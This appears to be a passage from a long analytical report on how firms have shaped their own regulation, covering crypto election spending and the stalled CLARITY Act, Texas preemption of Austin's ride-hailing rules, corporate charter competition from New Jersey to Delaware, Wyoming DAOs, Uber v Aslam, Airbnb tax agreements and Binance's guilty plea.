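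Many Democrats objected to Trump's stake in the industry. He had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in 2025, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Days before the vote, Republicans added a ban on federal elected officials issuing their own tokens. Democrats still objected because the Justice Department, led by Trump's former lawyer, would enforce the ethics rules.

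Banks opposed the CLARITY Act because it would have let crypto companies pay customers rewards for holding stablecoins, even though the GENIUS Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest. Small banks feared losing deposits that they lend to local businesses and farmers. Crypto companies compared the rewards to the cash back on a credit card.

EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican supporter of the bill, accused Democrats of rejecting protection for customers' money. But the vote was only on whether to take up the bill, so some of its opponents may have agreed with those protections.

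### The 2026 midterms

By most counts, the industry spent between $166 million and $176 million on the November 2026 elections, though some counts reach $200 million. The industry's committees had about $260 million available, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats.

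Brown ran again in Ohio, this time against Jon Husted, and the industry spent $64 million to defeat him, including $56.5 million from Fairshake. Brown won 49.7% to 45.5% with nearly all the votes counted. Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat in Wisconsin despite almost $2 million of help. Fairshake did better in Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million opposing an independent, Dan Osborn, and the Republican senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat.

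Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent money on. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted both primaries and the general election. By her count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing campaigns.

Fairshake's overall win rate is no evidence that its money had an effect. It won 84 of 92 races, and a committee that backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to choose a side in the other 18 races could have expected to win 83. The money may still have had an effect, since some of the candidates Fairshake chose might have lost without help.

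The industry's groups did not always agree on whom to support. Stand With Crypto gave an A to James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Digital Freedom Fund, which the founders of the Gemini exchange support, spent money against him, but he won.

### Whether money changed the law

The most direct cause of the Coinbase suit's end was the change of president, because the new president could replace the head of the SEC without waiting for Congress to change the law. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, so its money can't have won Trump the election. Other crypto money did reach him, including $1 million that Coinbase gave to his inauguration fund, and he had his own business interests in the industry.

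The industry already had substantial support in Congress before the 2024 elections. In May 2024 the House passed FIT21, an earlier market-structure bill, by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. Fourteen months later, 78 Democrats voted for the CLARITY Act, an increase of only seven after the industry had spent $130 million. However, some of the 71 may already have been thinking about Fairshake, which had attacked Porter and still had plenty of money.

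The Senate votes are harder to explain by money alone. Eighteen Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act in June 2025, but none voted to advance the CLARITY Act fifteen months later, when the industry was spending more. The Democrats who did not vote to advance it included Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who had backed crypto legislation before and had received about $10 million of support from a Fairshake affiliate in 2024.

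Politicians might instead have been responding to voters who own crypto. The industry often claims 52 million American owners, or about one adult in five. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that only 8% of adults had held or used crypto in 2024. The Pew Research Center asked whether people had ever invested in, traded or used it, and 17% said yes in 2024, compared with 16% in 2021. Such small growth can't explain why federal policy reversed in 2025. But the number of owners may still explain why some politicians were willing to listen, especially if owners care more about crypto than other voters do.

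Political scientists have long struggled to separate the effect of campaign money from the qualities of the candidates who attract it. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House*, Levitt (1994) compared elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. This controlled for most differences in their talent and appeal, and he found that spending had very little effect on the result. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that advertisements mattered more in races for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about the candidates for lower offices.

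Brown's two campaigns fit either view. He lost in 2024 by about 210,000 votes, so the industry's money decided the race only if it moved about 105,000 people from Brown to Moreno. The industry spent $40 million, which would be about $380 for each of those voters. That may have happened, but Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, and Brown did much better there than his party's presidential candidate. In 2026 the industry spent more, and Brown's position improved by about eight points. The president's party typically loses seats in midterm elections (The Straits Times, *US midterms*), and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, so Brown might have won by more without the industry's $64 million.

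The link between donations and lawmakers' votes is also weaker than many people assume. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed almost 40 studies of this link. In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no significant effect or larger donations went with less support for the donor's position. Lawmakers mostly voted according to their party, own beliefs and constituents' wishes.

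Money seems to buy access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available when told they would be meeting donors. A meeting may help a company most on a technical subject where few voters have a view, such as the custody of tokens.

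A threat can also work without showing up in the spending figures. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) models a group that threatens to support a politician's opponent unless the politician cooperates. If the politician gives in, the group doesn't have to pay. Brown's defeat in 2024 may therefore have influenced senators Fairshake never spent money on, because they believed its money had beaten him, even if he would have lost anyway. That belief was harder to hold after he won in 2026. Fairshake had also left Susan Collins of Maine alone, although she was one of the Republicans who voted against the CLARITY Act, and Gallego accused it of hypocrisy.

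Critics such as Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, see the spending as an attempt to buy special treatment for a product with no legitimate use. In her view, the CLARITY Act would have let the industry avoid securities regulation and made it look respectable. Critics also note that the bill gave most of the authority to the CFTC, a far smaller agency than the SEC.

The industry says it was asking to be regulated, and Coinbase did want rules, but ones that would let it keep its business largely intact. Before the Senate vote, Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase complained that tens of millions of Americans were buying products without clear oversight, and he said that even people who hate crypto should want rules for it. He was right about the gap in federal supervision, but Coinbase had fought the regulator that was already trying to supervise it.

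The evidence fits a limited role for election money. It probably helped get politicians to listen to the industry and made some reluctant to oppose it. CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* credits the 2024 spending with helping to elect dozens of the lawmakers who later passed the stablecoin law, although many of them were likely to win anyway. The money was not enough to keep Democratic votes once the bill had become a dispute about Trump.

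### Rules without a statute

In early December 2026 the CLARITY Act was still not law. Tillis's motion allowed the Senate to vote again, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Moreno, now its leading Senate sponsor, put its chances of passing before then at zero, according to *ABD'nin kripto yasası için gözler o tarihe çevrildi*, a report on the Turkish news site Haberler. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, hope to pass a new version with stronger ethics rules. Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's fiercest critics, is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee.

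The exchanges meanwhile depend on friendly regulators. In August 2026 the SEC proposed exempting some tokens from registration, and both agencies have kept writing rules since the Senate vote. Moreno thinks they could achieve 80% of what the bill would have done, in a form that is hard to undo. French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, disagrees because opponents can challenge agency rules in court. According to finanzen.ch's *Rückschlag für die Krypto-Regulierung* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in August that only a statute would last, since a later administration could withdraw the agency's rules.

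## Taking the question to a friendlier legislature

The crypto exchanges needed Congress because only federal law could settle whether their tokens were securities. But states make most American company and transport law, and they can also overrule their cities. A firm that can't persuade one legislature may therefore find another. It can ask a state to cancel a city's rules, or register in a state whose company law suits it and do business elsewhere.

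### Texas overrules Austin

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. After Austin's voters chose to keep fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers in 2016, the dispute moved to the Texas legislature, which passed House Bill 100 to cancel every city's ride-hailing rules. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 29 May 2017, and The Texas Tribune reported that Uber and Lyft said they had resumed service in Austin that day.

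Under the new law a ride-hailing company needed a state permit, for which it paid $5,000 a year, and had to check its drivers for criminal records, according to Government Technology. The checks went by name, as KUT, an Austin radio station, explained, and drivers no longer had to give fingerprints. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for two groups that campaign for workers, compares the law with the city rules it replaced:

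| | Austin | Houston | Texas law of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City permit for each driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on driving time | 12 hours in 24 | 12 hours in 24 | None |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |

Winning in the state legislature was also cheaper. Uber and Lyft together spent at most $2.3 million on lobbying in Texas in the first half of 2017, about a quarter of what they had spent on the Austin vote, which they lost.

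In *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2017), Abbott complained that a "patchwork" of local rules was driving businesses out of Texas. He had a point about trips between cities, since while Uber was away from Austin, one passenger could ride there from nearby Georgetown but couldn't ride back. Defenders of local control replied that communities know their own needs. Several Austin residents told The Texas Tribune that they supported RideAustin, a nonprofit that had helped replace Uber and Lyft, because it agreed to the fingerprint checks. Borkholder and colleagues doubted that different local rules were much of a burden for a company whose app could change its prices every three minutes.

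The patchwork argument supports having one rule for the whole state, but not a rule weaker than Austin's, since Texas could have required fingerprints everywhere.

Borkholder and colleagues report that by January 2018, 41 states had taken away some or all of their cities' power over ride-hailing. Alabama's law, for example, stops cities from taxing or licensing the companies but lets them ban rides that start within their limits, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ rights preemption in the U.S.* Still, Mobility Lab, a transport research group, found in 2018 that statewide rules were generally looser than city ones.

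The companies also preferred the states because only state or federal law could settle whether their drivers were employees. Alaska's labour department told Uber in 2015 that it had to pay for drivers' injury insurance as an employer would. Two years later the state legislature declared that the drivers were not employees, and about half the states passed similar provisions. Taxi companies and disability groups also had less influence in state capitals than in the city halls they had dealt with for years. In the Berkman Klein Center's *State TNC and MC Legislation* (2018), Gali Racabi observed that an industry known for asking forgiveness instead of permission had built its interests into state law.

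A higher government isn't always friendlier, though. Airbnb's trouble in New York City began with a state law, and by the start of 2018 Washington State had not overridden Seattle's ride-hailing rules.

### How one state's company law travels

A company can also choose a legislature before any dispute begins, by registering in the state whose company law it prefers. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply that state's law to the relations among the company, its managers and its owners, wherever the company operates. This law determines matters such as who can vote and what directors owe to shareholders, and it generally also determines whether the owners are liable for the company's debts.

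Suppose a company registers in Delaware but has its only factory in Ohio. An Ohio judge will apply Delaware law if a shareholder sues the directors for enriching themselves, but Ohio or federal law if the factory pollutes a river. The Supreme Court gave the usual reason for this internal affairs doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). Without it, a company with shareholders in many states could face conflicting demands about how to run itself.

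The doctrine has a few exceptions. California tries to apply some of its own voting rules to companies that are registered elsewhere but otherwise Californian, though Delaware's highest court rejected this in 2005. But in general a new organizational form needs only one willing state. Founders who want an unusual company can register it in a state they have never visited, whereas Uber had to win permission to carry passengers place by place.

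### New Jersey lets companies own companies

New Jersey showed how much one state could change the rules for companies. In the 1880s a company could usually do only what its charter and the law expressly allowed, and in most states that did not include owning another company's shares. Merging was also difficult, because a single shareholder could often block a merger.

These rules were a problem for Standard Oil, an Ohio company that refined about 4% of the country's oil in 1870 and controlled about 90% of the country's refiners by the early 1880s. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* (Lamoreaux, 2023) describes Standard's solution. Shareholders in the refining companies gave their shares to a board of trustees, dominated by Standard's officers, in exchange for certificates. The trustees could then vote the shares and run all the companies together. Other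 industries copied this arrangement, which gave the "trusts" their name.

State attorneys general responded by suing to cancel the charters of companies that had joined trusts. They usually won, because they only had to show that a company had exceeded its powers, not that it had restrained trade. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil to leave its trust, but the company evaded the order.

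New Jersey had already begun changing its law in 1888 to make mergers easier and let companies own shares in other companies. Instead of handing their shares to trustees, the owners of competing refineries could now exchange them for shares in a single New Jersey company, which could legally own the refineries' shares and appoint their directors. In 1896 New Jersey brought these changes together in a new general law, which allowed a company to last forever and to carry on any lawful business.

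The state did this largely for money. Growing numbers of companies from elsewhere were already registering there, and legislators saw a chance to attract more. The annual tax on companies was one-thousandth of the value of their shares, according to the New Jersey State Archives' *Tax Assessment Ledgers for Miscellaneous Corporations, 1884-1912* (1992), so a company with $1 million in shares would pay $1,000. By 1896 the governor could say the state was "practically out of debt".

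According to the New Jersey State Treasurer's *Report of the Joint Committee on Treasurer's Accounts* (1905), the tax on "miscellaneous corporations", which excluded railroads, brought in $2.4 million in the year to October 1905, or 51% of the receipts of the state's main fund. Some of that came from companies that actually operated in New Jersey, but the treasurer did not list their payments separately. The state also collected $108.40 from the estate of a man in Waltham, Massachusetts, because he had owned sixteen shares in the American Sugar Refining Company, a New Jersey corporation.

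In *Taxing Conditions*, Jerneck (2015) compared 28 attempts to change New Jersey's company law between 1830 and 1913, including failed ones. He concluded that whether the law changed or survived depended on how well it served established businesses and raised tax revenue. New Jersey's residents benefited from the revenue, while people across the country paid whatever extra the trusts could charge for oil and sugar.

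### Delaware takes the lead

Other states wanted the same income. Delaware passed an almost identical law in 1899. By 1902, companies that arranged registrations were advertising rival states to lawyers, and one advertisement claimed that South Dakota "beats New Jersey."

New Jersey's decline began before the 1913 antitrust laws that are usually blamed for it. Yablon (2007), in *The historical race competition for corporate charters*, shows that between 1901 and 1910 yearly registrations nearly tripled in Delaware and quadrupled in New York, while New Jersey's fell slightly. In 1913, Governor Woodrow Wilson persuaded New Jersey to pass seven strict antitrust laws, known as the Seven Sisters. The state soon backtracked for fear of losing its fees to Delaware, but never recovered its position.

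Delaware has kept its lead for about a century, although any state can copy its statute. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* attributes this kind of lasting lead partly to legal infrastructure. Delaware has a specialist court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, and a large body of past decisions that help lawyers predict future rulings. The law professor Roberta Romano argued that companies also trust Delaware because it depends on their fees, which gives it a strong reason not to turn against them as New Jersey did. That dependence is also one motive for Delaware's 2026 proposal for AI-managed companies.

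Companies can still move their registration to another state, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package in January 2024. Delaware's supreme court later restored the package, but by then the legislature had made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. In *The Corporate Census*, Verstein (2025) considers whether Nevada and Texas are ending Delaware's dominance.

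### Whether competition lowers standards

Charter competition is the rivalry between jurisdictions to win company registrations, and the fees they bring, by offering attractive company law. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued that it had become a race to the bottom, because managers usually choose where to register and a state that wants the fees will write rules that favour managers over shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

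Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked share prices. Suppose a state's law made it easy for managers to take 5% of the profits for themselves. Investors would pay less for shares in companies registered there, and raising money would cost those companies more. Someone could also buy one of them cheaply, re-register it in a stricter state and profit when its shares rose. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose laws that investors like, and states would compete to provide them.

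Romano found that share prices tended to rise when companies moved their registration, mostly to Delaware, which supports Winter's argument over Cary's. But companies often move when they are about to do something else, such as buy a competitor, which could raise the price by itself. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar ones registered elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian later found that this advantage existed only among smaller companies and had disappeared by the late 1990s. Winter's argument also depends on the threat of a takeover, but in the 1980s many states, including Delaware, passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. States seem to compete for managers' approval when managers' jobs are at stake.

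The early history doesn't look much like a race to the bottom either. Lamoreaux finds that by 1903, fifteen years after New Jersey's first changes, only six other states let companies own one another's shares, while 22 still limited how long a company could last. More states followed, and Jerneck counts 22 that allowed such ownership between 1889 and 1915, but 24 passed antitrust laws in the same period. Romano had pointed out that only a small state earns enough from registrations, relative to its budget, to make competing worthwhile, so larger states had less reason to give up their rules.

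Yablon finds support for both sides. New Jersey first designed its law to help trusts escape limits on anticompetitive behaviour, yet most company lawyers would now consider many of its other innovations sensible. West Virginia and South Dakota offered low fees and rules that protected promoters, but won little of the market. Investors probably helped to punish the laxest states.

But share prices protect only investors. When the sugar trust raised its prices, its shareholders gained at its customers' expense, so a law that made the trust possible could raise its share price. Cary and Winter were arguing about whether managers cheat shareholders. We can learn little from either answer about whether charter competition harms customers, workers or people a company injures, who have no say in where it registers.

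### What the host state keeps

Those people mostly depend on the state where the company does business. In 1869 the Supreme Court held that a corporation owed its existence to the state that chartered it, and that other states could admit it on their own terms or keep it out. States used this power against the companies New Jersey was chartering. Massachusetts ruled in 1894 that out-of-state companies could not carry on any business forbidden to its own companies. Oklahoma could refuse to let an unregistered out-of-state company sue in its courts, which made it risky for the company to rely on its contracts. Five states, including Texas and Illinois, required out-of-state companies to swear that they did not belong to a trust.

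Some states enforced these laws vigorously. In the early twentieth century, Texas, Missouri and Kansas were among those that sued companies such as Standard Oil and International Harvester. The states that gave up prosecuting were mostly in the East, where the big companies had their headquarters and largest investments. Lamoreaux argues that this pattern doesn't fit the idea that companies escaped regulation by threatening to leave, because a company can't easily move a factory it has already built. She puts more weight on politics within each state, and farmers who hated the trusts had more influence in the West.

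A New Jersey charter did not protect a company from federal law either. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up Northern Securities, a New Jersey company set up to own competing railroads, and in 1911 it broke up Standard Oil of New Jersey.

States have since lost much of their power to exclude companies chartered elsewhere, because the Constitution protects trade between states. They can still require licences, collect taxes, and apply their consumer, employment and criminal laws to anyone doing business there. Uber is a Delaware corporation, but that didn't exempt it from Austin's rules. A friendly state can let a company register with an unusual structure, but the company must still persuade other governments to permit what it does.

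### Wyoming's form for blockchain organizations

In 2021, Wyoming tried to attract a new kind of organization, the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. A DAO's members pool money and vote through a blockchain, often using programs called smart contracts to carry out the result automatically. Most DAOs had no legal form, so a court might treat them as partnerships and hold each member liable for the group's debts. English investors had faced the same danger after *Waugh v Carver*. In 2023, a federal judge in California let people who had lost money in a hack sue holders of one DAO's voting tokens as partners.

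Wyoming's law let a DAO register as a limited liability company. The DAO had to indicate its status as a DAO in its name, keep an agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers, and publicly identify its smart contracts. As first passed, the law also let founders choose whether members or an algorithm would manage the company, as long as somebody could update the smart contracts. The internal affairs doctrine gave members of a registered DAO a good argument for limited liability in other states.

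American CryptoFed became the first DAO to register as a company in Wyoming in July 2021. That November, the SEC began proceedings over CryptoFed's attempt to register two tokens, saying the filing lacked required information, including audited accounts. Wyoming had recognized CryptoFed as a company, but it could not exempt the tokens from federal securities law.

A few states followed Wyoming, including Tennessee in 2022 and Utah in 2023, but the best-known DAOs mostly did not adopt the new form. An ordinary limited liability company usually exists to make profits for its members, which suits a small investment club better than a network with thousands of anonymous token holders. In 2024 Wyoming created a second form for such networks, a nonprofit association with at least 100 members. Token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest crypto trading systems, voted to adopt it in September 2025.

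## What the accepted firms gave in return

The 2017 Texas act that cancelled cities' ride-hailing rules also required Uber and Lyft to get a state permit and vet their drivers. An act of 2015 had already set minimum insurance. If legislatures usually attach duties to the permission they give, a firm that gets the rules changed still has to follow the new rules, which it helped to write.

### A ride-hailing statute in detail

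The insurance rules fill a gap between two policies. Ordinary car insurers usually refuse to pay for accidents while the owner is driving for money, and the ride-hailing companies at first covered little beyond the ride. On New Year's Eve 2013, a driver hit a family crossing a San Francisco street and killed a six-year-old girl. He was logged in to Uber's app but had no passenger, and Uber said he was not providing a ride for the company at the time.

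Many states then divided a driver's time into phases and set a minimum level of insurance cover for each. The middle row below comes from the Texas Insurance Code's *Insurance Requirements*. The last column shows how much the minimum cover would pay a pedestrian with $300,000 of injuries if the driver was at fault.

| What the driver is doing | Minimum liability cover in Texas | Paid to the pedestrian |
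|---|---|---|
| Driving with the app off | The driver's own policy, $30,000 per injured person | $30,000 |
| Logged on and waiting for a request | $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 per incident, $25,000 for property | $50,000 |
| On a job, from accepting the request until the last passenger gets out | $1 million per incident | $300,000 |

The Texas Insurance Code has required the $1 million of cover since January 2016. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature proposed extending the waiting driver's minimum to the drive to the pick-up point. On that drive, the pedestrian's $300,000 would fall to $50,000.

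The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *TNC Operations Guide* explains that drivers don't need a state permit, but the company must approve them. The company therefore does much of what a city licensing office does for taxis. It must check each driver's criminal and driving records and turn away anyone convicted of drink-driving, theft or violence in the previous seven years.

Texas charges ride-hailing companies small fees. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Apply for a New Transportation or Delivery Network Company Permit* lists an application fee of $10,500. The state sets the yearly fee to cover the cost of running the scheme, and the Texas Occupations Code's *Fee* (2017) bars it from charging per driver or vehicle. A company with 10,000 drivers pays about a dollar per driver to enter the market, while one New York taxi medallion once cost more than $1 million.

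The statute also spared the companies an employer's duties under state law. The Texas Occupations Code's *Drivers as Independent Contractors* makes a driver a contractor "for all purposes" if the company meets four conditions and both sides agree to it in writing. The company must not set the driver's hours, stop the driver using rival apps, limit where the driver works, or forbid other jobs. Uber could easily accept these conditions, since it wanted drivers to come and go. They don't cover who sets the fare or who can remove a driver from the app. Federal wage law has its own test for who is an employee, which a state cannot change.

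### Uber v Aslam

Britain's Supreme Court looked at the matters that the Texas test leaves out. Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who had driven for Uber in London, claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday. British law gives these rights to "workers", a category between employees and people in business for themselves. Uber's contracts described it as a booking agent for thousands of independent drivers.

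In February 2021 the Court unanimously rejected that description. Lord Leggatt reasoned that Parliament passed these laws to protect people with little bargaining power, so a company can't escape them by writing a contract that says they don't apply. He noted that Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalized drivers who turned down too many trips, used passengers' ratings to decide which drivers could stay, and kept passengers and drivers from dealing with each other directly. The Court also upheld an earlier finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and willing to take a trip.

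Uber announced in March 2021 that its more than 70,000 British drivers would get holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage. But the minimum wage applied only from when a driver accepted a trip, so a driver who was logged in for 40 hours and spent 15 of them waiting would be guaranteed it for 25. The drivers still had no protection against unfair dismissal, because only employees have that right.

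London drivers could choose their hours and work for other apps, so the Texas test would probably have classified them as contractors. The outcomes differed partly because Uber could negotiate the wording of a new law with Texas legislators, while in London two former drivers had the right to sue it under an existing law.

### Taxes and addresses in home-sharing

Many cities tax hotel stays. Airbnb's hosts often owed the same tax, but few collected it, and cities did not know who the hosts were. In 2014 Airbnb began signing agreements with cities to collect the tax itself. In San Francisco, where the rate is 14%, a guest who books three nights at $200 pays $84 in tax. Airbnb adds this to the bill and pays the city one sum for all such bookings.

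A city could therefore receive the money without learning which homes it came from. Dan Bucks, a former head of Montana's revenue department, examined some of these agreements in 2017 and found that they often let Airbnb withhold hosts' names and addresses from tax officials and often excused unpaid tax from earlier years. The American hotel industry's trade association paid for his study, but Airbnb's behaviour in New York City supports his point about names. When the city required booking websites to hand over monthly data on hosts in 2018, Airbnb sued and won an injunction, then settled in 2020 and agreed to provide much of the data.

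The tax agreements may have made Airbnb more acceptable to city treasurers, but they did little for neighbours who wanted the city to enforce its limits on short lets. Registration helps them more, because an official can match the registration number on a listing to an address. San Francisco's settlement and New York's Local Law 18 both required the website to check that number.

The European Union took up the same method in Regulation 2024/1028, which began to apply on 20 May 2026. Its Court of Justice had ruled in 2019 that Airbnb, unlike Uber, was an online service, partly because hosts set their own prices. That limited the rules that each country could impose on the company, so common rules on data had an obvious use. Where a country or city runs a registration scheme, the regulation works in steps:

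1. The host submits the address and other details online, and gets a registration number automatically.
2. The website asks for the number, displays it on the listing and makes random checks.
3. Each month the website sends the authorities the address, the registration number, and how many nights and guests the host has had.
4. If the host's details are false, the authorities can suspend the number and order websites to remove the listing.

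The regulation neither permits nor bans short lets. Barcelona can still allow its tourist licences to expire, and the regulation will make it easier for the city to see who keeps renting to tourists without one.

### Binance pleads guilty

Binance grew by ignoring the money-transmission rules that other exchanges had accepted on identifying customers and reporting suspicious transactions. It opened in 2017 and for years let people trade after giving only an email address. It never filed a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

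In 2019 Binance announced that it would block American customers, then helped its biggest ones stay. Staff phoned them and encouraged them to provide information suggesting they lived elsewhere. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told staff that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". The company began requiring identification from all users in August 2021, but let those who had not provided it keep trading until May 2022. Its system matched buyers and sellers without regard to sanctions, so it caused more than $898 million of trades between Americans and people living in Iran.

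In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, including a $1.8 billion fine and $2.5 billion in forfeited money. The total was about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion that the U.S. Department of Justice said Binance had made from American users. Those users' trading also made the exchange more attractive to customers elsewhere, so Binance probably gained more than $1.6 billion from them. It was still the world's largest crypto exchange in 2026.

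Binance also had to accept two outside monitors, described in a letter to the authorities from two Democratic congressmen and eight colleagues (Casten and Meeks, 2026). The consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance reports to the Justice Department for three years. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has access to Binance's books for five years on behalf of the Treasury. The Treasury can demand a further $150 million if Binance breaks the terms.

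Binance soon tried to reduce this supervision. Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported in September that prosecutors were discussing ending the Justice Department's monitorship early. PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement* noted that the department had already released three other companies from their monitors, including the mining group Glencore. In October, Donald Trump pardoned Zhao, who had served four months in prison.

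In February 2026, newspapers reported that $1.7 billion had passed through Binance to wallets linked to Iran-backed groups, and that Binance had suspended or dismissed the investigators who noticed the transfers. In April, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the Justice Department whether it had discussed ending the monitorship early. Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026) reports that the Treasury wrote to Binance the same month to ask for records and staff interviews, and that the company promised full cooperation. According to Casten and Meeks, both monitorships were still in force in May.

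By September federal prosecutors were investigating whether Binance had broken the sanctions on Iran again, though they had announced no new charges, according to Mint's *Binance faces US criminal probe over Iran sanctions violations*. The next month the head of the Justice Department's criminal division confirmed that officials were reviewing whether the company had kept to the 2023 settlement. If it broke the settlement, prosecutors could revive the old charges. The Straits Times' *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal* adds that Binance says about 1,500 people, a quarter of its staff, work on compliance.

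These duties were already law when Binance started, and prosecutors forced it to obey them, so it did not accept them in return for a change in the law. The SEC did give up its demand that exchanges register as securities exchanges. It dropped its separate suit against Binance in May 2025, as it had dropped the one against Coinbase, but this did not affect Binance's guilty plea.

### What gave way and what replaced it

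| | The rule that gave way | The duty accepted | Who became answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-stock companies (England) | The need for a charter or a private act; later, shareholders' full liability for debts | Registration, public disclosure, the word "Limited" in the name | The company, up to the value of its assets, and its directors for fraud |
| Ride-hailing (Texas) | City permits and fingerprint checks for drivers | A state permit, insurance by phase, checks on drivers' records | The company to the state; the driver and insurers to people hurt in a crash |
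| Home-sharing (San Francisco) | The ban on short lets in ordinary homes | Tax collection, registration of hosts, removal of unregistered listings | The host for the letting; the website for the bookings it handles |
| Crypto exchanges (United States) | The SEC's demand for registration, dropped without a new statute | Customer identification and reports of suspicious transactions, already required by law | The exchange and its executives |

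In every row, the rule that was dropped or loosened had limited who could enter the business or on what terms. The duties firms took on in return mostly concern how the business runs, and many of them fall on the company rather than on the drivers, hosts or customers who use it.

Firms that help write their own rules seem to offer what they can do cheaply and centrally, and to resist whatever would change their business. Insurance costs money, but a large company can buy it for every driver at once, and software can add a tax to a bill. Uber and Lyft left Austin over fingerprint checks, which slowed driver recruitment, and they have fought employment duties almost everywhere. Airbnb paid hotel taxes for years before it would routinely give cities its hosts' addresses.

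Some of these cases were closer to trades than others. The 1844 act let English promoters incorporate by registration and also required disclosure. The Texas act of 2017 combined permission with duties too, but its insurance rules were already two years old, so the companies didn't accept them in exchange for ending Austin's fingerprinting rule. In New York City, Airbnb took on new duties under Local Law 18 while the state's ban stayed in place. In Britain, a court gave Uber's drivers their rights, and Uber received nothing in return.

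### Whether anyone escaped

All four kinds of firm still had people whom a court could hold responsible. Zhao went to prison. In 2016 a Paris court fined Uber €800,000 and two of its executives €30,000 and €20,000, but suspended half of each fine. When the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878 after years of false accounts, its directors went to prison. Its shareholders had unlimited liability, and having to pay the bank's debts ruined most of them. In 1879 Parliament made it easier for banks to limit their shareholders' liability, and in return required newly limited banks to have a yearly audit.

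The founders of a crypto trading business called bZeroX made the most deliberate attempt to escape regulators. In 2021 they handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, in the hope that regulators would have nobody to pursue. In 2022 the CFTC fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO, serving the legal papers partly through a chat box on its website. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in 2023 a judge fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website shut down. The CFTC could punish the founders because they had run the business before they handed it over. If the business had started without them, the CFTC might have found nobody to punish.

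A firm can also be answerable to an official without being answerable to the people it harms. Texas can withdraw Uber's permit, but a pedestrian who suffers $300,000 of injuries when hit by a driver waiting for a ride request may recover only $50,000 from the insurer and nothing from a driver who has no money. Since September 2023, Texas law has also protected the company from claims over a driver's negligence, unless the company was grossly negligent or failed in its own duties to vet and supervise the driver. Similarly, a creditor of Aron Salomon's boot company knew that Salomon had run the business but could not make him pay.

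### How long the duties lasted

Several of the duties weakened once the firms were established. Parliament required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, dropped the requirement for most of them in 1856 and did not restore a compulsory audit until 1900. California, which created the ride-hailing category, had made the companies carry $1 million of cover for passengers hit by another driver with too little insurance. From January 2026 it cut that to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Uber and Lyft had complained about the cost, and in return for the cut they dropped their opposition to a law letting drivers form unions and bargain collectively.

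In home-sharing, by contrast, the duties grew. Airbnb at first paid taxes on behalf of hosts it would not name, and it now has to send European authorities their addresses every month. Tenants and hotels kept pressing for this disclosure after the first rules proved hard to enforce. The $1 million of accident cover has no similar organized support, because most of the people who benefit from it have not yet had an accident. Binance's duties have stayed the same on paper, but its founder's pardon and the talks about the monitor suggest that enforcement depends heavily on who is in office.

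### The forms that failed

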